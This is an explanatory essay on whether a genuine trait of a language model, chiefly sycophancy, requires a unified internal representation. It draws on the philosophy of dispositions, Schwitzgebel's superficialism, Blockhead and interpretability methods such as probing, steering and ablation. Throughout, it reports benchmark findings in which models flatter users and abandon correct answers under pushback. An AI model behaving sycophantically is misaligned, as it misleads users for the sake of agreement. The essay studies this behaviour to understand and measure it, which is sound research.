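# Whether a genuine model trait requires a unified internal representation

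## Traits, dispositions and internal representations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers often describe these models with words for human character, such as "sycophantic", "cautious" or "honest". Such a description attributes a trait to the model, meaning a lasting tendency to respond in a characteristic way across many situations, and researchers may use it to predict how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

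Sycophancy is the most closely studied case. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, define it as flattering or agreeing with a user excessively, usually at the cost of truth. In practice, researchers measure it one setting at a time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three separate benchmarks for sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back, a benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often it echoes the user's subjective opinions, and Elephant measures how often it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

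Sycophancy can vary by topic even within one kind of test. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gave a model both sides of each topic, twenty times each. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side every time and with the other 95% of the time. On vegetarianism, it agreed with one side in 85% of trials and never with the other, and on the shape of the earth the split was 100% to 0%. The model therefore went along with both sides on pets but favoured one side on the other two topics. Whether it has one trait, several or none may depend on what goes on inside it, but this is disputed.

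### Traits as dispositions

Philosophers class traits as dispositions, properties defined by what their bearer would do under certain conditions. The standard example is fragility, which a glass has even if nothing ever strikes it. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses a glass to distinguish four things: the disposition is fragility, its manifestation is shattering, the circumstance that triggers the shattering is a blow, and the causal basis is the properties of the glass that help cause the shattering.

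A glass well packed for shipping seems as fragile as ever, even though it would survive being struck. This is a counterexample to the obvious definition of a disposition, on which a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reviews several revisions to this definition. In one, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would produce the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the possible situations of the right kind, and that the disposition is stronger the larger that proportion is. Sycophancy scores resemble this measure, since each is a proportion taken over a small sample of possible conversations. The account also shares a difficulty with benchmark design, because someone has to decide which situations count and how much weight each one gets.

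A multi-track disposition is one that shows itself in many kinds of response, or under many kinds of condition. Fragility is an example, because fragile things break when struck and also crack under twisting, shaking or steady pressure. Most metaphysicians accept that multi-track dispositions exist, though E. J. Lowe denied it.

Human character traits are multi-track, meaning that each one shows up in many kinds of action and attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person not only tells the truth but also prefers honest friends, raises her children to be honest, and dislikes stories in which a swindler comes out ahead. The entry therefore warns that it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of one action, or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons. A model's responses to a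 thousand prompts of the same type are such a series. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* adds that a trait must hold across different situations, since someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers is unlikely to strike anyone as honest.

A virtue is a demanding kind of trait because it requires acting for the right reasons, which a lasting tendency alone does not. One disagreement between the views is whether words such as "honest" carry this requirement when people apply them to a language model.

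### One trait, many mechanisms

A disposition's causal basis is the internal property, or set of properties, that makes a thing behave as it is disposed to. For the glass, it is something about the microstructure. In 1982, Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson defined the basis as the property "or property-complex" that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. Where the disposition involves chance, the basis and the stimulus are together sufficient for the relevant chance of the manifestation. This definition fits language models rather well, because they usually pick each token partly at random and so their dispositions involve chance.

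Prior and her colleagues also argued that every disposition must have some causal basis. If a blow is bound to break the glass, then something about the glass, together with the blow, is sufficient to break it. By the same reasoning, something inside a sycophantic model produces the sycophancy. Everyone in the dispute can accept this, but they disagree about whether the basis has to be a single thing. The term "property-complex" allows it to have several parts.

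Multiple realization occurs when different underlying mechanisms produce the same higher-level property. A spring trap and a glue trap both catch mice, but by different mechanisms. Two corkscrews of different shapes that both work by screwing and pulling don't qualify, because they are variants of one design. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives an example from cognitive science, memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

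Those cases involve different systems, but the harder case for traits is a single system that uses different mechanisms in different situations. Claims of multiple realization also need detailed checking. Polger describes ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could apparently still see, so their sight seemed to have a different neural basis. Sceptics replied that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the two abilities may have been less alike than they seemed. They also pointed out that the rewired tissue had grown some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, so the mechanisms may have been less different. Both doubts apply to models that appear to flatter through different mechanisms.

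### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers called activations for every token in the text, often several thousand per token. The layer computes an update from this list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens (a step called attention), and adds the update to the list. The running total passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and most research on traits examines it.

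Activations form a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. A direction in this activation space is also given by a list of *d* numbers. If activations tend to lie further along some direction when a model flatters than when it does not, that direction is a candidate trait direction, a direction associated with the trait.

The simplest way to extract one is by difference in means. Researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that do not, record the activation at a fixed place in each, average the two groups separately, and subtract:

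v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

If activations had only two numbers, with flattering replies averaging (3, 1) and plain ones (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0), because the groups differ only in the first number. A new activation's score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. An activation of (2.5, 4) would score 5, which is closer to the flattering average's score of 6 than to the plain average's score of 2. Two directions can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

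The formula captures every average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones, so the result depends heavily on the choice of examples. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because a model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 may be bad at subtraction rather than sycophantic. Baez and colleagues trimmed their conversations until the sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones had the same average length, but they still warn that unintended features of the data may remain. Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of extraction and call the resulting directions persona vectors.

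Researchers do three main things with directions.

Probing tests whether activations carry information about the trait. The researcher checks how well a simple classifier, or just the score along v, separates flattering replies from plain ones, using replies that were not used to fit it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flattering example scores higher than a randomly chosen plain one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high value shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Baez and colleagues mention an earlier study by Genadi and colleagues in which probes could read sycophancy from the activations, but using the probe's direction to change behaviour had little effect.

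In steering, the researcher tries to change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, replacing h with h + αv, and then observes the output. A positive α should produce more of the trait and a negative α less. In the two-number example, α = 1 moves (2.5, 4) to (4.5, 4). If flattery rises and falls with α, the researcher has evidence that a probe cannot provide, because it suggests that the direction has some causal effect on flattery.

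Ablation removes the direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives the recipe, which comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). First rescale v to length one and call the result r. Then, at every layer and every token, subtract from the activation whatever part of it lies along r:

h ← h − r (r · h)

In the example, r = (1, 0), so ablation turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). Steering with a negative α subtracts the same amount everywhere, while ablation removes whatever is present along r and leaves zero. If the trait vanishes under ablation, the model's usual way of producing it depended on that direction or on something else the ablation damaged. If the trait survives, the model has at least one other way to produce it.

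### What "unified" can mean

Asking whether a trait has something unified behind it can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

A "unified internal representation" may mean a single identifiable state or feature inside the model that carries information about something and accounts for the trait wherever the trait appears. Baez and colleagues use "unified" in roughly this way when they report that one of their two models has a "more unified" representation of sycophancy. A representation that accounts for the trait differs from the trait concept, which is the model's representation of what the trait is. A model needs such a concept to describe a courtier in a novel as a flatterer, but it can have the concept without flattering anybody.

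They may instead mean one shared cause, an internal factor that helps to produce all of the trait's manifestations, whether or not it represents anything. A general bias towards "yes", for example, could lead a model to praise weak essays, concede factual disputes and echo political opinions, even if the bias itself represented nothing. Philosophers' favourite parallel is electric charge, a single property of a particle that helps to determine the force on it at every distance from every other charge. *Powerful properties and the causal basis of dispositions* claims that whenever an object has a multi-track disposition, it has a property that contributes causally to the manifestations. If that is right, a model with separate mechanisms for separate settings either lacks the multi-track disposition or has a common property that nobody has noticed.

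A unified trait may instead mean one coherent pattern of behaviour, which an observer can test for without examining the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs show such a pattern. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, which were screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They gave each model 16 different requests about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's replies, they inferred a single number for its degree of belief about each case, then used that number to predict the remaining replies. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

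A single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple rules, under which a higher degree of belief always makes the matching action more likely. Allowing the hidden state to be two numbers brought no detectable improvement. To test sycophancy in a similar way, researchers could estimate a model's readiness to flatter from its comments on essays, then check whether that estimate predicts its behaviour in political conversations. A good prediction would show that the model's behaviour is coherent, but not what internal mechanism produces it.

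### What a trait is and what counts as evidence for it

Arguments about traits and internal states involve two questions. The constitutive question is whether having a trait consists partly in having a certain kind of internal state. The evidential question is whether finding such a state is good evidence that the model has the trait. Marriage illustrates the difference, since a valid ceremony is part of what makes someone married, while a ring is only decent evidence that they are.

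Philosophers have long argued about what constitutes a disposition. David Armstrong held that a disposition is identical with its causal basis, so brittleness is the microstructure that makes things break. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson objected that some things are fragile because of irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. Fragility can't be identical with both, they argued, because the two are not identical with each other. Prior and Jackson went on to defend the view that being fragile is having some property or other that plays the right causal role. Stephen Mumford took a position in between, holding that each instance of fragility is identical with an instance of its basis, but the general property is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions treats the matter as unsettled.

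*AI Wellbeing* (2025) arranges theories of belief and desire by how much inner structure they require. Dispositionalism and interpretationism require the least. Dispositionalism holds that believing something is having a suitable set of dispositions. Interpretationism holds that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well attributing them predicts what it does. Representationalism is the most demanding because it requires an inner state that represents what is believed. Views about traits vary in the same way. Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism holds that the right dispositions are enough, while other views require an inner state that produces the behaviour.

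Deciding whether a trait requires an internal representation does not settle how useful such representations are as evidence. Someone who thinks sycophancy is only a pattern of behaviour can still value a trait direction, because it may help predict how the model will behave in untested conversations. A failed search for an inner state may also carry little weight, even with someone who thinks that state is essential. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of an agent that is described very well in terms of beliefs and aims but has no easily accessible internal representations to match. Those representations could be absent, or current tools could miss them, and only their absence would bear on whether a trait requires them.

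### Three imagined models

Three imagined models illustrate the differences. All three are tested on the same fixed list of prompts, in which users ask for feedback on essays, dispute factual claims, or talk about politics. The models flatter users equally often, both overall and in each setting.

Model A has one internal state that produces all three kinds of flattery. The model praises the essay, backs down on the fact or echoes the political opinion when this state is strong, and does none of these when it is weak. A direction extracted from the essay prompts should also work for politics, both as a probe and in steering.

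Model B has a separate mechanism for each setting. One inflates its praise for written work, another makes it back down when the user contradicts it, and a third fits its political answers to the user's views. Any one could be removed without affecting the others. This is multiple realization within a single system, so a direction extracted from the essay cases might have no effect on the political ones.

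Baez and colleagues found rough real counterparts to these imaginary models when they compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT, steering with the direction for either kind worked nearly as well on the other. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it worked much less well. Neither model matches its imaginary counterpart exactly, since even in Llama, steering with the direction for the other kind had some effect.

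Model C has a stored reply for every tested prompt. It looks up the prompt and prints the reply, and its replies are flattering exactly as often as those of the other two models. It has no stored replies for other prompts, so its score can't be used to predict how it would respond to them.

The closest parallel to Model C in the older literature is David Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish. The dish is not fragile, but a man nearby hates styrofoam, and whenever he hears a styrofoam dish being struck, he comes and tears it apart. So the dish would break if struck. Philosophers call the man a mimicker, because he produces the manifestation of a disposition that the dish seems to lack. Lewis replied that fragile things must break through a certain direct and standard process, and that the man's intervention is not such a process. Sungho Choi suggests instead that the dish, with that man nearby,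 is disposed to break when struck, and lacks only the disposition to break when no such interference is present. The parallel is imperfect because the man is outside the dish, while Model C's stored replies are part of the model.

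## The view that a pattern of behaviour is enough

On the pattern view, a model is sycophantic if it has the right dispositions, whatever produces them. Since 2002, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a version of this view, which he calls superficialism. He writes mostly about belief, but he models belief on personality traits, which he takes to be the easier case.

### Superficialism

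Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines superficialism about a property as the view that whether a thing has the property depends entirely on readily observed facts about it. Which facts count as superficial varies with the purpose. One superficialist about cats might count a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Another might also require a heart and kidneys, treating internal organs as superficial but not DNA.

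He counts three kinds of disposition as the surface of a belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when she wants a beer (a behavioural disposition), to feel surprised if she finds none (a phenomenal disposition, one concerning conscious experience), and to conclude that there is beer in the house (a cognitive disposition). Brain states lie beneath the surface and matter only because they support these dispositions.

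In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) calls a cluster of this kind a dispositional stereotype. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes getting angry at minor provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight. Being hot-tempered just means matching the stereotype closely enough, and how close the match must be depends on why someone is asking.

A failure to match the pattern sometimes doesn't count. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but won't say so because speaking would set off a bomb, his silence is no evidence against the belief. Schwitzgebel thinks no strict rule separates excused failures from real ones, but it matters how wide a range of circumstances the failure covers and how important those circumstances are. By this standard, an instruction to criticise harshly could excuse a sycophantic model's bluntness, since the flattery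 would return once the instruction was gone. Bluntness in every conversation about medicine, with no instruction to explain it, would be harder to excuse.

Schwitzgebel's main example of a trait in *Superficialism about Belief* (2020) is extraversion. On his account, an extravert is someone who enjoys parties, talks a lot and seeks out company. She may have a big "E" written in an extraversion box in her mind, a stored representation that meeting new people is good, or an "alpha-dongle" connected to a "beta-flipper". Something must produce her dispositions, but what produces them does not affect whether she is an extravert.

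Schwitzgebel presents this account of extraversion as intuitively plausible and does little to argue for it. His arguments about belief and other attitudes give the view more support, and they apply fairly well to traits. Two of them are thought experiments in his *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). In one, aliens arrive and trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleasure when they succeed, and admire each other's bargains. Nobody knows anything about their biology, but it seems natural to say that they value molybdenum over gold. In the other, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in the part of Andi's mind that supposedly holds her beliefs. But Andi guesses three feet when anyone asks, and is astonished when a zookeeper tells her the truth. It seems wrong to say that she believed it all along.

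The alien case suggests that an attitude requires no particular inner structure, and the Andi case suggests that an inner structure isn't sufficient for one either. The counterpart of Andi would be a model that had a strongly active "sycophancy" state but never flattered anyone and never would. Calling that model sycophantic seems perverse.

He also has a practical argument. Suppose people kept "believe" for creatures with a human inner architecture and invented "schmelieve" for creatures that behave and feel the same but work differently inside. They would soon want a third word for what both groups share, and it would be the most useful of the three because they could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing their inner architecture. Similarly, if researchers reserved "sycophantic" for models with a unified internal representation, users worried about bad advice would need another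 word for all the models that flatter them.

This view is compatible with an inner representation. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, says that a superficialist can accept that a stored representation explains why someone acts as a believer does. The person's dispositions would still make them a believer, and the representation would only produce those dispositions. Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists face a dilemma. If they say that a representation is present whenever the right dispositions are, they agree with him in different words. If they commit to a specific internal design, they risk being empirically wrong, and the design has less to do with what people care about when they attribute beliefs.

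### In-between cases

Few people are extraverted in every respect, and superficialism allows for this. In Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper, a student called Ellen sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine for a man. It is fair to say that she believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if the question is how often she will make mistakes. She is sure of the rule in most situations and would reject it if the exceptions came to mind, which is different from having middling confidence in it. Schwitzgebel concludes that once all her dispositions are clear, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

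Sycophancy scores can hide a similar split. A model that flatters users in half of its test conversations might do so at random on every subject, or it might always flatter them about their essays and never about facts. Both models would score 50%, but only the second has sharply divided dispositions. The model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* that went along with both sides on pets, but with only one side on vegetarianism, looks like a real in-between case. On Schwitzgebel's account, describing that split answers the question of whether the model is sycophantic, as far as that question has an answer.

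Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his account and describe its advantage over representationalism in these cases as "alleged". A developer deciding whether to release a model may also find "in some ways" an unhelpful answer. But finding an internal state would not obviously help, because the developer would still have to decide how much flattery is too much.

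### The requirement of conscious experience

Schwitzgebel's own version of superficialism requires more than behaviour. He holds that a system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer, because phenomenal dispositions are part of the stereotype for belief. *AI Wellbeing* calls theories with such a requirement "wide dispositionalism" and theories without it "narrow dispositionalism".

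Schwitzgebel describes traits in the same terms, as dispositions to act, feel and think in characteristic ways. Extraverts enjoy parties, so if models have no experiences, a model could not be a full extravert. Experience seems to matter less for sycophancy, because most of the stereotype of a sycophant concerns what someone says to please other people. Even so, on a strict reading of his view, a pattern of behaviour is never quite enough for a trait.

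Schwitzgebel avoids this problem with a second concept, "belief*", which keeps the behavioural and cognitive parts of the stereotype and leaves out experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when relevant to something else, rarely contradicts it, and keeps to it unless new evidence appears. This is still a demanding test. In March 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted across and arrived at cobalt in the same reply. He thought the models of that time probably had no beliefs* on such matters, though they did well with common knowledge such as the capital of France.

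"Sycophantic" could likewise describe the behavioural and cognitive pattern without any commitment about experience. Benchmarks for sycophancy test only that pattern. *AI Wellbeing* goes further and questions the original requirement, pointing out that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that wide dispositionalism explains more than a narrow version with cognitive dispositions. He defends the wide version on practical grounds, because people who ask what a friend thinks also want to know how she feels. However, he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural superficialism, which applies most easily to language models.

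### Multiple realization and the chess program

In 1967, Hilary Putnam gave an argument for separating mental states from mechanisms that doesn't depend on Schwitzgebel's views. He attacked the theory that each mental state is a particular physical state of the brain. If hunger were such a state, every animal that can be hungry would have to be capable of it, including the octopus, whose nervous system is very different from a mammal's. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one psychological word applies to both mammals and octopuses while their physical states differ, and a single such case would refute the theory.

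Jerry Fodor extended the argument to scientific laws in 1974. His example was Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. People have used metal, paper and strings of shells as money, so a physical description of every monetary exchange would be a long list of unrelated events, but the law can still be true and useful. In the same way, a generalization such as "models that echo users' political opinions also overpraise their essays" could hold across many models that share no mechanism.

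This argument has two gaps when applied to traits in language models. It concerns differences between systems, not the harder case of several mechanisms within one model. It also doesn't lead to superficialism. Fodor himself dropped the demand for a single physical mechanism but still thought that beliefs were inner representations, which different physical materials could carry. Jaegwon Kim also questioned whether categories that group different mechanisms together support predictions at all, comparing them to jade, a name that covers two different minerals.

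Daniel Dennett's best-known example is closer to the pattern view. In a 1977 review of a book by Fodor, he recalled hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program's code corresponded to the thought that the queen should come out early. The tendency emerged from interactions between rules and calculations about other things.

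The chess program is a good parallel for a language model's trait because its designer could accurately describe a tendency in its play without finding that tendency written anywhere. The example shows that the tendency doesn't need to be represented, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause. If the program gave too much weight to the number of squares its pieces could reach, for instance, that one setting could bring the queen out early in many different positions without representing anything about when queens should move.

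In a comment on his 2020 post, Schwitzgebel says that Dennett's view attributes beliefs to chess machines, a consequence he wants to avoid. He names the role of conscious experience as one of the most important differences between his view and Dennett's.

### Traits with a mixed basis

In the philosopher Edouard Machery's account, the mechanisms behind a trait vary within one person. Psychologists often distinguish explicit attitudes, which people can report, from implicit ones, which operate automatically and can't be detected by introspection. Machery argues in *What is an Attitude?* that this distinction applies to mental states, whereas attitudes are traits. A racist attitude, for example, is a broad disposition to behave and think in certain ways. It depends on a mixture of associations, beliefs, emotions and capacities for self-control, which he calls its psychological basis, but it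 isn't identical with any of them or with the whole collection.

He compares implicit attitudes to "implicit cowardice". If someone sincerely thinks he is brave but behaves like a coward, we need not suppose that he has an implicit cowardice alongside an explicit courage. He is a coward who is wrong about himself. By the same reasoning, a model that describes itself as frank but flatters its users is a flatterer whose self-description is inaccurate.

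Machery's main evidence is that indirect measures of attitudes, such as timed tests of how quickly people associate two concepts, predict behaviour poorly. He says that in areas such as race relations, where asking people their opinions predicts behaviour poorly, indirect measures do just as badly. This could be because each test detects only one or two parts of an attitude's mixed basis, but it could also be because the tests are unreliable, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

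If he is right, the basis of a model's sycophancy might include a bias towards agreement, a tendency to lose confidence under pressure, and a habit of praising written work. A probe that detected only the bias towards agreement would predict the model's flattery in some conversations and miss it in others. Those misses would result from the probe's narrow scope and would not show that the model lacked the trait.

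### From recognition to character

A single word for a varied collection of tendencies could still be just a label. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what evidence would show that it was more. Many people who use Anthropic's model Claude think they can recognise its replies, even ones they haven't seen before. Loi calls the quality they detect "Claudish" and distinguishes three things it might be: a set of stock phrases, such as "load-bearing"; a public stereotype, which a parody can reproduce; or a character that appears across different tasks and persists without the familiar phrases. Only such a character would be projectible, meaning that observed cases support predictions about new ones.

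Loi makes two conditional inferences, the first from recognition to character. Suppose readers who don't know which model wrote a reply can judge how Claudish it is, that they largely agree, and that their judgements hold up on unfamiliar tasks after stock phrases are removed. The best explanation may be that the replies come from a real organization of dispositions. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo. Other guitarists can imitate the style, but that doesn't make it unreal. The inference fails if something else explains the readers' judgements better, such as the length of the replies or features common to all of one company's models.

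The second inference is from character to a compact cause. If the same manner appears when a model edits, disagrees and gives advice, one coordinated internal organization may explain this better than a set of unrelated rules. Loi takes the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues as an example of what such a finding could look like. To test the idea, researchers would look for a pattern of activations that predicted how Claudish new replies seemed to readers better than vocabulary or length could. Steering the model with that pattern would then have to change what the model treated as important and how it handled disagreement. If steering only added stock phrases, the pattern would be a control for style.

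Loi argues that the second inference can fail while the first still stands. The first is a claim about behaviour, based on behavioural evidence, and requires no assumptions about how the model works. Even if researchers found no compact cause, the character's causes might be spread across the network, change with the context, or come partly from the user's side of the conversation. Conversely, a direction that made a model sound more Claudish would not show that the model had a Claudish character before anyone steered it.

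Loi acknowledges that neither inference has evidence to support it yet. The second is hard for outsiders to test because, to Loi's knowledge, no public interface gives access to Claude's activations. The first step should be easier for sycophancy than for Claudishness, since researchers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer without relying on trained readers. But "sycophancy" would still have to meet the condition Loi sets for character, which is that the word must support predictions about new cases and not only redescribe old ones.

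### Measuring a tendency from behaviour alone

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, tried to make such predictions. They call a model's systematic tendencies "propensities" and estimate them entirely from its answers. Their method adapts item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. The standard formula gives the probability that someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly:

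P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and a controls how sharply the probability rises as ability increases. More ability always helps, but too much or too little of a tendency can lead to a wrong answer.

One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, while a reckless one gambles on the $500. Each question therefore has an "ideal band" of risk aversion, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the formula needs one factor for each limit:

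P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The first factor is small when the tendency θ is too weak, and the second is small when θ is too strong. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers use a steeper slope for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at the band's limits. The band for the gambling question runs from −3 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 chooses correctly about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time.

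The researchers measure a model by finding the value of θ that makes its right and wrong answers most likely. They built sets of about 250 easy questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question from a written guide. The researchers then told twelve models to show each tendency at seven different strengths. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the instructed strength and the measured one was at least 0.9, although for one model's introversion it was only 0.12.

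This is good evidence that the method can detect a tendency. It is weaker evidence about lasting traits, because instructions produced most of the tendencies. But the models also differed without instructions. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking.

Adding ratings of tendencies improved prediction only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions each model would get right, first from ratings of the abilities each question required and then with ratings of the relevant tendencies added. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70. They also tried six existing benchmarks not designed to test these tendencies. When they tested the classifiers on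 a benchmark left out of training, the tendency ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved prediction for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.0068). When they mixed questions from all six benchmarks in training and testing, the average gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

These tests are also only indirect evidence of whether a trait carries over to new situations. The added ratings described the questions, and the classifiers did not use the value of θ measured for each model. A more direct test would measure a model's ultracrepidarianism on one set of questions and use that number to predict its mistakes on another. Smolin and Wilder ran a test closer to this for belief, and the results were much stronger for the most capable models.

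### Whether a trait explains anything

Someone might explain a model's praise for a weak essay by saying that the model is sycophantic. If being sycophantic is just being disposed to do such things, this explanation seems to amount to saying that the model praised the essay because it tends to praise weak essays. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have raised this kind of objection to superficialism about belief.

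Schwitzgebel concedes that a superficialist, asked why an extravert enjoyed a party, can say little more than that extraverts tend to enjoy parties. In his made-up example, parties release "gamma juice", which floods the alpha-dongle and sets off the beta-flipper. Someone who discovered this would have a better explanation, if these things existed and they could measure them.

Schwitzgebel replies by drawing a comparison with astronomy between Copernicus and Newton. Astronomers could predict the path of Mars across the sky, but they disagreed about what moved it. Some said that it rode on a crystalline sphere, while others proposed magnetic forces from the sun or a vortex of tiny particles. These accounts sounded more explanatory than a table of positions, but they were all wrong. An astronomer who only fitted the motion of Mars into its known pattern had a safer claim, and defining a planet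 as a sphere that rides in a vortex would have been a mistake. Schwitzgebel thinks that theories of how the mind stores beliefs are at a similar stage. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses representationalists of treating "a cartoon sketch of the mind" as though it were real.

The comparison supports patience, but Newton did eventually find the mechanism, and his explanation of the orbits was better than any table. Researchers may not have to wait as long with language models, because they can read every weight and activation of an open model, and nobody can examine a brain that completely. In a comment on his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel accepts that if a detailed representationalist theory turned out to be perfectly right, scientists would have stronger reasons to use "belief" for the states it described. That would weaken his case, though perhaps not destroy it.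 He also insists that even if scientists found the neural basis of extraversion, extraversion would not be that basis. Interpretability research could therefore undermine his bet that inner architecture is messy, but it would have less effect on his claim about what people care about when they attribute traits.

Another, simpler answer to the charge of emptiness is that explaining behaviour by a trait has implications that could be false, even if the explanation leaves out the mechanism. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile suggests that the blow need not have been unusually hard. Saying that a model praised a weak essay because the model is sycophantic suggests that it didn't misjudge the essay and wasn't following an instruction to be kind. This explanation also implies that the model would probably have praised a different weak essay, and that it might back down in an argument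 about facts.

### Models A, B and C

On the pattern view, Models A and B are equally sycophantic, as long as their flattery extends to conversations outside the fixed list of prompts. Model A's single state and Model B's three mechanisms are different causal bases for the same trait. Model B is a clear case of the trait rather than an in-between one, because it is disposed to flatter users in all three settings, even though separate mechanisms produce the flattery.

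The drawback is that the word "sycophantic" doesn't show how the two models might respond differently to training. If a developer trained both to stop overpraising essays, Model A might also stop flattering people about politics, while Model B continued. The developer might care about that difference more than about anything the models have in common. A defender of the pattern view can reply that this difference concerns how to change the trait, which is a separate question from whether a model has it. Similarly, people who want to know whether a friend is vain usually aren't asking how to make her less vain.

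Model C isn't sycophantic, even though its test score is the same, because it has no answers to questions outside the list. At most, it is disposed to flatter people who use certain exact words. Asking it one new question would be enough to discover this, without looking inside the model.

The verdict changes if Model C has a stored reply for every possible conversation, like Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. No test of its behaviour could then distinguish it from the other two, and a purely behavioural superficialist would have to call it sycophantic. Schwitzgebel similarly concludes that, on a purely behavioural theory, a creature made of solid balsa wood has beliefs if it always acts exactly as a believer would. He could deny that the enlarged Model C was a full case of sycophancy if it had no conscious experience, but he could not deny this because it looked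 up its replies.

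## The view that a trait needs an inner state that produces it

On the inner-state view, a model is sycophantic only if internal states of a certain kind cause its flattery. Philosophers have mostly defended this view for belief, where it is called representationalism, or for intelligence, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to traits. The arguments also support different requirements. One rules out only systems that look up their answers, others require a representation, and hardly any require a single representation.

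### Blockhead

Ned Block published the argument behind the enlarged Model C in 1981. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and rejected the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. He imagined a judge who types messages to a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers write down a sensible reply to every possible opening message, then to everything the judge might type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the conversation so far in this table and prints the next reply. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would pass any test of that length.

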